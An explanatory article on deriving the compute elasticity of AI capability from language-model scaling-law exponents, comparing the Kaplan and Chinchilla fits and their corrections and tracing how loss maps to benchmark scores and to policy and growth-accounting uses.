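# Deriving the compute elasticity of AI capability from scaling-law exponents

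## What a compute elasticity is and what it is used for

The compute elasticity of AI capability is the percentage by which an AI model's capability rises when its developer uses one per cent more computation to train it and changes nothing else. Economists also use elasticities to describe how demand responds to price or how a factory's output responds to extra machines. Here the output is what the model can do, and the input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The elasticity matters because training compute has been growing quickly. It has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,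 2026).

Researchers have most carefully measured how fast a language model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows, which is narrower than the elasticity of capability. They call the fitted relationships scaling laws. A scaling law contains an exponent, and deriving the elasticity of capability from it takes several more steps, each of which can change the number.

### A slope on logarithmic axes

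Write Y for capability and C for training compute. The elasticity is

ε = d ln Y / d ln C

where ln is the natural logarithm. A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is a percentage change in the quantity itself, so ε is a ratio of two percentages. Cunningham and colleagues describe it equivalently as the local slope of output against input on logarithmic axes. "Local" matters. If Y is a power of C, so that Y = C^a, the curve is a straight line on those axes and the elasticity equals a everywhere. With any other curve the elasticity depends on where along it a model sits.

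Suppose the elasticity is a constant 0.1:

- One per cent more compute multiplies capability by 1.01^0.1 ≈ 1.001, a gain of 0.1 per cent.
- Ten times the compute multiplies capability by 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26, a gain of 26 per cent.

Many studies report the gain per tenfold increase in compute, which is easy to confuse with a compute elasticity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) has examples of both. Merali gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each person to one of thirteen language models or to no model. Experts also graded, on a scale from 0 to 7, what the models produced on the analytical tasks with no human involved. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

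That is a slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. Dividing it by ln 10 (about 2.30) gives 0.22 points per unit of ln C, and dividing that by the model's grade gives the elasticity. The elasticity is about 0.063 for a model with a grade of 3.5 and about 0.037 for a model with a grade of 6. It falls by about two fifths between those grades even though the slope is constant.

Merali regressed the logarithm of people's task completion time on compute and found a coefficient of −0.0608 per tenfold increase in compute. Because time is already in logarithms, dividing the coefficient by 2.30 gives the elasticity, about −0.026. This estimate is shaky, since chance alone could easily produce a slope of that size (p ≈ 0.31). When Merali graded the analytical work that people did with a model's help, the grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used, so the elasticity was roughly zero.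 The same models therefore have quite different compute elasticities depending on which output is counted as capability.

### Compute, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, the computer works through a large body of text and, token by token, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. Hence the usual approximation:

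C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The loss, L, is the model's average prediction error per token, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides by Chang, defines it as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats; at one in seven, it is about 1.95. Researchers call the exponential of the loss, which is 8 or 7 in these examples, the perplexity.

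No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is only partly predictable. After "the capital of France is" there is one likely continuation, and after "she opened the door and saw" there are thousands. Scaling laws therefore include a constant, the irreducible loss E, which is the fitted estimate of what would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, and this is the part that more compute can remove. When developers balance parameters against data so as to get the lowest loss for their budget, it falls approximately as a power of compute:

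L − E = B × C^(−γ)

Researchers estimate the constants B and γ from training runs, and γ is the compute exponent. A relationship of this form is a power law, which is a straight line with slope −γ on logarithmic axes. The elasticity of reducible loss with respect to compute is therefore −γ.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published the best-known fits, but disagreed on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Such disagreement is common. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), points out that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train their models and the optimisation method they use, and that any of these choices can change the resulting law.

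### From loss to capability

People who ask how capable a model is do not usually want an answer in nats. They want to know whether it can fix a bug or solve a physics problem, and how it compares with last year's model. So the route from compute to capability is a chain:

training compute → reducible loss → task score → capability scale

Each arrow has its own elasticity. By the chain rule of calculus, the elasticity of the whole is their product. With R for reducible loss and S for the task score,

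d ln Y / d ln C = (d ln R / d ln C) × (d ln S / d ln R) × (d ln Y / d ln S)

In an invented example, one per cent more compute lowers reducible loss by 0.15 per cent, each one per cent fall in reducible loss raises the score by 0.8 per cent, and each one per cent rise in the score raises the capability scale by 2 per cent. The compute elasticity of capability is then 0.15 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.24. A 50 per cent error in any one of these factors produces a 50 per cent error in the elasticity.

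All the factors must also come from the same model at the same point on its curves. A model that already answers 98 per cent of a test's questions correctly can hardly raise its score, even if its loss keeps falling regularly.

Researchers have measured how scores depend on loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, a 2024 study of 104 models, relates perplexity to average task error through another power law. The capability scale, by contrast, is partly a choice of units. Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity of about 6.5. They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and they acknowledge that another definition would give a different elasticity.

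In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) write the scaling law as Y = C^α′ and report values of α′ between 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide selection of models. They also mention work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with exponents as high as 0.6. Doubling the output takes about a thousand times as much compute at an exponent of 0.1, and about a million times as much at 0.05. The midpoint of their range, 0.1, is 1/65 of the 6.5 above.

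The two estimates concern different outputs. Douglas and Verstyuk derive their formula from a scaling law for loss that treats the minimum possible loss as a separate constant, so Y in their formula behaves like the inverse of reducible loss. They measure how compute affects loss and call the result performance. This definition is legitimate, but it leaves out how a lower loss leads to finished tasks.

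### Growth accounting

Douglas and Verstyuk also estimate the effect of compute in a second way, which owes nothing to training experiments. They treat AI research as an industry that turns computing equipment K and researchers L_R into results:

Y = A × K^α × L_R^(1−α)

This is the Cobb–Douglas production function, which is standard in economics, and A stands for productivity. In a competitive industry each input earns a share of revenue equal to its elasticity, so they could calculate α from the national accounts. Payroll is about 80 per cent of the value that American research and development firms add, which leaves α ≈ 0.20 for equipment. With computing resources doubling every two years, an elasticity of 0.2 implies that output doubles every ten years (ignoring growth in the number of researchers), which is about how long AI papers and patents have taken to double.

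Benchmark results fit less well, since they have doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing is constant, but they suspect it has grown. They point to Nvidia, whose revenue rose from 1 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022.

Doubling the output takes 32 times the compute with an elasticity of 0.2 and 1,024 times with 0.1. That difference makes it hard to agree with them that the closeness of the two figures is noteworthy. They explain that the figures might differ because α describes a whole field with all its equipment, while α′ describes a particular model on a particular task. They add that 0.2 may be too high because it attributes to equipment everything that does not go to payroll.

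The production function leads to the identity for which most people want an elasticity in the first place. Write g for a growth rate. Then, with training compute as the only measured input,

g_Y = ε × g_C + residual

The growth rate of capability equals the elasticity, ε, times the growth rate of compute, plus a remainder that analysts credit to better algorithms. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who used it in 1957 to separate technical change from capital accumulation. Both growth rates come from the data, so setting ε too low makes the residual too large. For example, if log capability grows by 0.30 a year and log compute by 1.0, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the residual from 0.10 to 0.20.

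The error can grow further when analysts express algorithmic progress as growth in algorithmic efficiency, as they often do. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency and compute matter only through their product, called effective compute, then the residual equals ε × g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing the residual by ε gives g_A. In the example, halving the elasticity raises g_A from 0.5 to 2.0, which quadruples the apparent speed of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind Epoch's index, considers progress both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute, and the elasticity is the conversion rate between them.

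The residual may include more than algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured efficiency gains may result from larger compute budgets, because some innovations improve efficiency mainly at large scale.

### Who needs the number

Economists who model AI progress need the compute elasticity to judge whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop depends partly on the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. They use the compute elasticity in its place, assuming that only effective compute matters. They call the compute elasticity "precisely the object estimated by scaling-law studies", which is true of studies that relate a capability index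 to compute but not of studies that fit the loss. Their value of 6.5 comes from the first kind of study. At that value, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent; their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 per cent. If the elasticity were half as large, the threshold would be about 31 per cent.

Forecasters use the same accounting to estimate what happens if compute grows more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They assume that compute also drives algorithmic progress, and conclude that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, their model predicts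 a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. They do not need the value of the elasticity, because the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth already includes it, but they do need it to stay constant. They checked this on two families of models and found roughly straight lines with some flattening at the top, but they do not regard the check as decisive.

Analysts of compute policy use the elasticity to estimate how much a restriction on compute reduces capability. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the assumption that high training compute implies high capabilities and risks. Export controls on chips rest on a similar assumption. If controls leave a country with the same algorithms as its rival but a tenth of the compute, its models will be 21 per cent less capable with an elasticity of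 0.1, and 68 per cent less with an elasticity of 0.5.

The length of the delay, by contrast, does not depend on the elasticity. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, the country reaches its rival's present level in about two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this erosion of the controls' effect as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. How much a delay matters depends on the capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes capabilities for which further improvement always confers an advantage from those for which the important thing is crossing some threshold. Controls can sustain a lasting gap in the first case but only postpone the crossing in the second.

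Policy models also contain other kinds of elasticity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international agreements to restrain AI, uses a "research elasticity" of 1/2, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace at which capability advances. Using this number as ε in the growth-accounting identity would be a mistake, because it describes the speed of progress rather than the level of capability.

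## From loss-scaling exponents to an elasticity of loss

The first step from compute to capability is the effect of compute on loss, and the two best-known studies of this step seem to disagree by a factor of three. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as the 0.050 power of training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that implies a compute exponent of about 0.155. Much of the gap arises because the 0.050 applies to the whole loss, while the 0.155 applies only to the reducible part, L − E.

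### Loss as a pure power of compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. On logarithmic axes, the lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute lay close to a straight line over eight orders of magnitude. They fitted it with

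L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant of 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. With that much compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats.

Since this is a pure power law, the elasticity of loss is −0.050 at every scale. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

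The exponent of 0.050 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates. Most of the runs used batches of about half a million tokens, which wastes compute on small models. Without the correction, the exponent is 0.057. To correct it, Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small enough batch. They recommend the corrected value for predictions.

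They also reached nearly the same number by another route. They had measured how loss depends on model size (exponent 0.076), on the number of parameter updates (0.76) and on the best batch size (0.21). A bigger budget has to pay for all of these together, and the reciprocals of the exponents add up:

1 / (1/0.076 + 1/0.76 + 1/0.21) ≈ 0.052

A pure power law has no floor, so it predicts that loss will approach zero if compute grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, but they saw no levelling-off in their data and left the floor out. They did find that two of their formulas contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop-days, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the training data could support. The formulas cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats, which they conjectured might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language. They called the numbers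 highly uncertain.

### Adding a floor and balancing the budget

Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into their formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Researchers often call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained to test their findings.

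The formula has no C in it. To get an elasticity with respect to compute, one has to find the lowest loss that a budget can buy. With C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives

L − E = A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term but leaves less compute for data, so the second term grows. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N turns it into

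α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side is the rate at which the loss falls per percentage increase in parameters, and the right side is the same rate for tokens. Increasing either by one per cent takes one per cent more compute. If parameters lowered the loss faster than tokens did, the developer could reduce the loss further by shifting compute from tokens to parameters, so the two rates must be equal at the optimum.

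Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Now put these back into the loss formula. Raising N to the power −α produces a term proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Raising D to the power −β produces exactly the same power of C. The two penalties therefore shrink in step, and so does their sum:

L − E = Q × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The constant Q combines A, B, α and β. (It plays the part of B in the earlier version of this formula, since B now belongs to the data term.)

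Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so the reciprocals add as before. The compute exponent γ is always smaller than both α and β. When α and β are equal, γ is half their common value, because ten times the compute then allows only about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues mention theoretical reasons to expect exponents of about one half for both terms, which would make γ about 0.25, but their fitted exponents were lower.

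### Published and corrected values

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hence

γ = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

The unrounded constants, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 0.155. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this fit and could not. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. After dropping five outliers, they fitted the same formula and found α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values give

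γ = (0.3478 × 0.3658) / (0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.178

so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88.

In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed this to Besiroglu and colleagues. Rounding also introduced error. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 barely changes γ, but it inflates the data term for a model trained on 100 billion tokens by about 13 per cent, or about 0.04 nats. That is a lot when the whole reducible loss may be a few tenths of a nat.

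The refit is preferable because it matches the data more closely and agrees with the Chinchilla team's other methods. The original constants imply that a model on the scale of Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The team used 20 because their other methods had pointed to that ratio, and the refitted constants also give about 20.

Those other methods found the best model size directly, by comparing runs with equal compute or by picking out the lowest of many training curves. They did not use the loss formula and do not yield γ. Several methods therefore support the advice on how to split a budget between parameters and data, but the compute exponent in the original paper depends entirely on the faulty fit.

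### Why the elasticity of total loss shrinks

The elasticity of total loss follows from differentiating L = E + Q × C^(−γ). The derivative is dL/dC = −γ × Q × C^(−γ−1). Multiplying by C and dividing by L gives

d ln L / d ln C = −γ × (L − E) / L

The elasticity of total loss is −γ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. As compute grows, that share falls and the elasticity moves toward zero. The following values use the refitted constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43) and assume the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens.

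| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Elasticity of total loss | Elasticity of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 0.20 billion | 5.0 billion | 1.22 | 3.03 | −0.071 | −0.178 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 7.0 billion | 144 billion | 0.35 | 2.17 | −0.029 | −0.178 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.10 | 1.92 | −0.010 | −0.178 |

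The reducible share of the loss falls from 40 per cent at the smallest of these scales to about 5 per cent at the largest. Ten times more compute removes 34 per cent of the reducible loss in every row, but this lowers the total loss by 13.5 per cent in the first row and by only 1.8 per cent in the last. Judged by total loss alone, extra compute would therefore seem to have almost no effect at the largest scale.

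Whether that conclusion is fair depends on what the floor means. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text that a model has to predict. No model can predict these tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same amount. This lowers the elasticity of total loss, although the models are exactly as good as before, and leaves the elasticity of reducible loss unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues argued that the distance from such a floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might mean a large improvement in quality.

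Changing the units of loss, by contrast, leaves both elasticities unchanged. Converting nats to bits multiplies L and E by the same factor, as does converting loss per token to loss per character on the same text. The constants A, B and E also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, so comparing the floors of two studies requires checking how each one did this. The conjectured floor of 1.7 nats and the originally fitted 1.69 nats are not directly comparable, because they come from different texts and different tokens.

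The two kinds of exponent are easy to confuse. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives γ as above but then plots the decline in excess loss over the years using an exponent of 0.063, which is typical of fits to total loss without a floor. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 13.5 per cent of the excess loss, compared with 34 per cent at 0.178. The same confusion may affect the range of 0.05 to 0.15 that Douglas and Verstyuk quote for their performance exponent. The ends of that range are close to the exponents in the two original papers, so part of it could reflect the choice of formula rather than differences between models.

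### Reconciling the two exponents

The table suggests how a constant −0.050 could have arisen. In the refit, the elasticity of total loss passes through −0.050 at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a little more than one petaflop-day. But the refit elasticity is steeper at smaller scales, where most of the early experiments lay, so the missing floor alone does not explain why those experiments produced such a straight line.

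Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, supply the other part of the explanation. A language model begins with an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of both model size and compute, because this gave them cleaner trends. In a large model, the omission makes almost no difference. In a small one, the table may hold most of the parameters. From the model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues listed, Pearce and Song found that

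total parameters ≈ N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

where N′ is the number of parameters outside the table. The two parts are equal when N′ is about ten million. Well below that, the cube-root term dominates, and one per cent more counted parameters adds only about a third of a per cent to the true total. Growth therefore looks more expensive than it is, and loss appears to fall more slowly. This flattens the curve at its lower end, which is where the lack of a floor would have made it steep. The two distortions partly cancel, and a curve can pass for a straight line.

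To test the explanation, Pearce and Song used the formula with a floor to simulate training runs for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They excluded embeddings from both the parameter and compute counts. They then fitted a power law with no floor to the simulated results. The exponent was 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the original ones. They were trying to reproduce 0.057, the value before the correction for batch size.

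That closes most, but not all, of the gap from 0.178, and the corrected 0.050 is even further away. Pearce and Song claim only a rough reconciliation, and list other differences between the studies that could account for the rest, including the training text, the tokens and the optimisation settings. They recommend that future work count all the parameters and include a floor.

### The exponent for model size is a different exponent

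Most of the argument over these two papers has been about how large a model should be for a given compute budget. In the formula with a floor, the best size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). Kaplan and colleagues estimated a ≈ 0.73, which implies that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a ≈ 0.50, which implies that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

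They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as their company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) equates the better balance between parameters and tokens with having 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM.

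Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement over a with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the older set-up and got an exponent of 0.835 on one of their two datasets. (The uncorrected figure in the original was 0.88.) They then changed one thing at a time:

- Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token, lowered a to 0.706.
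- The older study had started every run with a long warm-up, during which the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) rises gradually. Small models had hardly finished warming up when their budgets ran out. A shorter warm-up brought a down to 0.602.
- Lowering the learning rate over the course of each run, to suit its length, changed a only to 0.571. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that this was the main cause of the disagreement.
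- Choosing the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, with a constant learning rate, gave 0.497.

Pearce and Song found much the same effect of parameter counting in five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They measured a = 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The exponent a does not determine the elasticity of loss, because a depends only on the ratio of α to β, while γ depends on how large they are. If α and β are both 0.20, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.10. If they are both 0.36, a is still 0.5 but γ is 0.18. Two laboratories could therefore agree on how to allocate a compute budget and still disagree by almost a factor of two about γ.

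With well-tuned settings, Porian and colleagues found a ≈ 0.5, matching the refit, but their loss curve, which also has a floor, has a compute exponent of only about 0.1. At 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute, compared with 49 times at 0.178. They then trained one larger model, with 901 million parameters and about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend, so the lower exponent is not simply a bad fit, at least over that range.

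Their runs may still understate the exponent that a large developer would see. They used a constant learning rate for this fit. Lowering the learning rate during training had barely affected the best model size, but it reduced the loss more at larger compute budgets, so the loss seemed to fall faster with compute. Their budgets were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which makes the loss floor harder to estimate. The data do not show how much of the gap between 0.1 and 0.178 comes from each cause.

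Porian and colleagues also noticed that the older method's errors in loss and compute almost cancel by coincidence. Its long warm-up and large batches each made the loss of small models too high, by up to half a nat, and it undercounted the compute those models used. When loss is plotted against compute, the old curve therefore lies nearly on top of the corrected one. An exponent for loss can thus look sound while the exponent for model size from the same experiments is badly wrong.

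### How an error in the floor spreads

Researchers do not observe the irreducible loss, E, directly. They infer it from the curvature of a curve fitted to models whose losses are still above it. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82 nats, which is below the 2.00 to 5.00 nat range of the colour scale on the chart from which they recovered their data. The original estimate was 1.69 nats. The difference of 0.12 nats is larger than the total reducible loss that their refit predicts at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

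A simple calculation shows what such an error does. Take the refit's total losses of 3.03 nats at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and 2.17 nats at 6 × 10^21 FLOP as if they were measurements. For any assumed floor, exactly one exponent fits both points:

γ = ln[(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)] / ln(C₂/C₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses at the smaller and the larger budget. The exponent then gives a prediction for a thousand times more compute.

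| Assumed E (nats) | Implied γ | Elasticity of total loss at 6 × 10^21 | Predicted total loss at 6 × 10^24 | Elasticity of total loss at 6 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | −0.048 | 1.56 | −0.048 |
| 1.693 | 0.149 | −0.033 | 1.86 | −0.014 |
| 1.817 | 0.178 | −0.029 | 1.92 | −0.010 |
| 1.900 | 0.207 | −0.026 | 1.97 | −0.007 |

The same two measurements are compatible with exponents from 0.048 to 0.207. Without a floor, the exponent is close to the 0.050 of the pure power law, partly by luck, because the early experiments covered a different range and counted compute differently. With floors between 1.69 and 1.90, γ varies by about 40 per cent.

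A higher floor makes the reducible loss more responsive to compute, because the same improvement is a larger share of it, but makes the total loss less responsive at larger scales, because less reducible loss remains. Across the last three rows, the elasticity of total loss is fairly stable at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, at the edge of the assumed data, but varies by a factor of two at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Near the refit's value of E, an error of 0.01 nats in E changes γ by about 0.003. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, equivalent to about 0.009 in γ. Their standard errors for α and β are 0.02 each. If those errors are independent, they give γ a similar standard error of about 0.007 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.164 to 0.192, which excludes the original value of 0.155.

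The intervals in the original paper were far narrower than this. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that a, calculated from the loss formula, lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an interval about 50 times as wide at the same level of confidence. They calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The cause was again that the fitting program stopped too soon. To measure uncertainty, Hoffmann's team had repeated the fit on many random selections of their runs, a procedure called bootstrapping. Each repetition stopped close to where it had started, so the answers hardly varied.

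Even a correct interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty within one set of runs and one formula. The exponent of about 0.1 from Porian and colleagues differs from the refit's estimate by more than ten of the refit's standard errors. The spread between studies is therefore the better guide to the likely error when γ is applied to a new model with different data and training methods. Architecture and type of text can also change the exponent.

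The formula remains open to revision. Hoffmann and colleagues saw that the curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly even on logarithmic axes, so small and large models lead to different projections. They left the problem to later work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends treating any such law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

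*Skaling* (2026) combines exponents like those of the formula with a floor and an interaction between model size and data like the one in the older work. On one collection of training runs, both the new formula and that of Hoffmann and colleagues account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss when fitted to a full grid of model and data sizes. Their errors on the most distant predictions are also similar, at 2.32 and 2.46 on the study's scale. When the formulas are fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the errors are 1.57 for the new one and 9.82 for the old one. A close fit to the available runs is therefore weak evidence that an exponent will hold far beyond them.

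An interaction between model size and data need not invalidate the derivation of γ. In the form that Kaplan and colleagues used, the loss is a power of the sum of the two penalties. Minimising the sum therefore minimises the loss, and the compute exponent is again αβ/(α+β). The elasticity changes because the fitted values of α and β change.

### Matching the elasticity to the next step

Which of the two elasticities to use depends on the next step of the calculation. The right input is −γ if that step measures how task scores respond to a one per cent change in reducible loss, and −γ(L − E)/L if it measures how they respond to a one per cent change in total loss. Both combinations give the same answer when the constants are right, because the factor (L − E)/L cancels.

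Using −0.178 in a step that requires a change in total loss makes the final elasticity about 19 times too large at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 times too large at 6 × 10^18 FLOP. A check on small models could therefore easily miss how serious the error becomes at larger scales.

Some studies relate scores to the loss in nats and use no percentages at all. For these, the matching quantity is

dL / d ln C = −γ × (L − E)

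In the refit, one per cent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.0022 nats at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and by about 0.0002 nats at 6 × 10^24. The compute elasticity of capability stays constant between those scales only if the same reduction in loss raises capability by about twelve times as large a percentage at the upper end as at the lower.

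## From loss to task scores

Test scores can respond to compute less smoothly than the loss does. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and usually report the percentage answered correctly. As that percentage nears 100, its elasticity must shrink toward zero, even if the elasticity of reducible loss stays constant. How fast it shrinks depends on the formula that links loss to score.

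### Answers that must match exactly

Suppose a question has one right answer, n tokens long, and a model earns credit only if it produces every token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With an average loss of ℓ nats per answer token, that product is

p = exp(−nℓ)

The question fixes the answer completely, so all of this loss is reducible. Assume that ℓ falls as the −γ power of compute. One per cent more compute then lowers nℓ by γ per cent, and because ln p = −nℓ, the elasticity of the score is

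d ln p / d ln C = nγℓ

A model with a loss of 0.05 nats per token gets 61 per cent of ten-token answers right and 0.7 per cent of hundred-token answers. With the exponent of 0.178 from the refit of the Chinchilla law, the compute elasticities of these scores are 0.089 and 0.89. Ten times the compute multiplies the first score by 1.2 and the second by 5.4.

Since nℓ equals ln(1/p), the elasticity equals γ ln(1/p). Calculating it therefore requires only γ and the score p, not the loss or the length of the answers. With γ at 0.178, the elasticity is 0.82 at a score of 1 per cent, 0.12 at 50 per cent and 0.002 at 99 per cent.

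A formula like this can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If the hundred-token example starts with a tenth of the compute, and compute then rises tenfold four times, the scores are 0.05, 0.7, 3.6, 11 and 23 per cent. On a chart, the score seems to stay near zero and then rise steeply, although the loss per token falls by the same 34 per cent at every step. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly in large models, arise from scoring rules of this kind.

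The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of half the questions on a benchmark correctly and a 1 per cent chance on each of the rest, its expected score is 45.5 per cent, for which γ ln(1/p) gives an elasticity of 0.14. Applying the formula to each half and averaging the gains gives only 0.028, because the model has little room to improve on the easy questions and starts from almost nothing on the hard ones. Deriving a real benchmark's elasticity from a loss exponent therefore requires some evidence about how difficulty varies across its questions.

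### An average error that decays with loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues replaced the fixed constants with fitted ones in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, their study of 104 models. They related the average error rate over many tasks to the loss on a sample of web text:

error = u − v × exp(−wL)

Here u is the error rate of a very poor model, and v and w are constants estimated from the data. Setting u and v to 1 and w to n gives the exact-answer formula, except that L is now the total loss.

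To find the elasticity, note that one nat less loss lowers the error at a rate of w × (u − error). Since the loss falls by γ(L − E) nats per unit of ln C,

d ln error / d ln C = −γ × w × (L − E) × (u − error) / error

As an invented example, suppose that losses follow the refit of the Chinchilla law, that u is 85 per cent, and that the average error is 70 per cent at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and 50 per cent at 6 × 10^21. Then w is about 0.99, and the elasticity of the error rate is −0.046 at the first scale, −0.043 at the second and −0.020 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A researcher with data from only the first two scales could reasonably assume that the elasticity is constant, and would then overestimate its magnitude at the third by about a factor of two.

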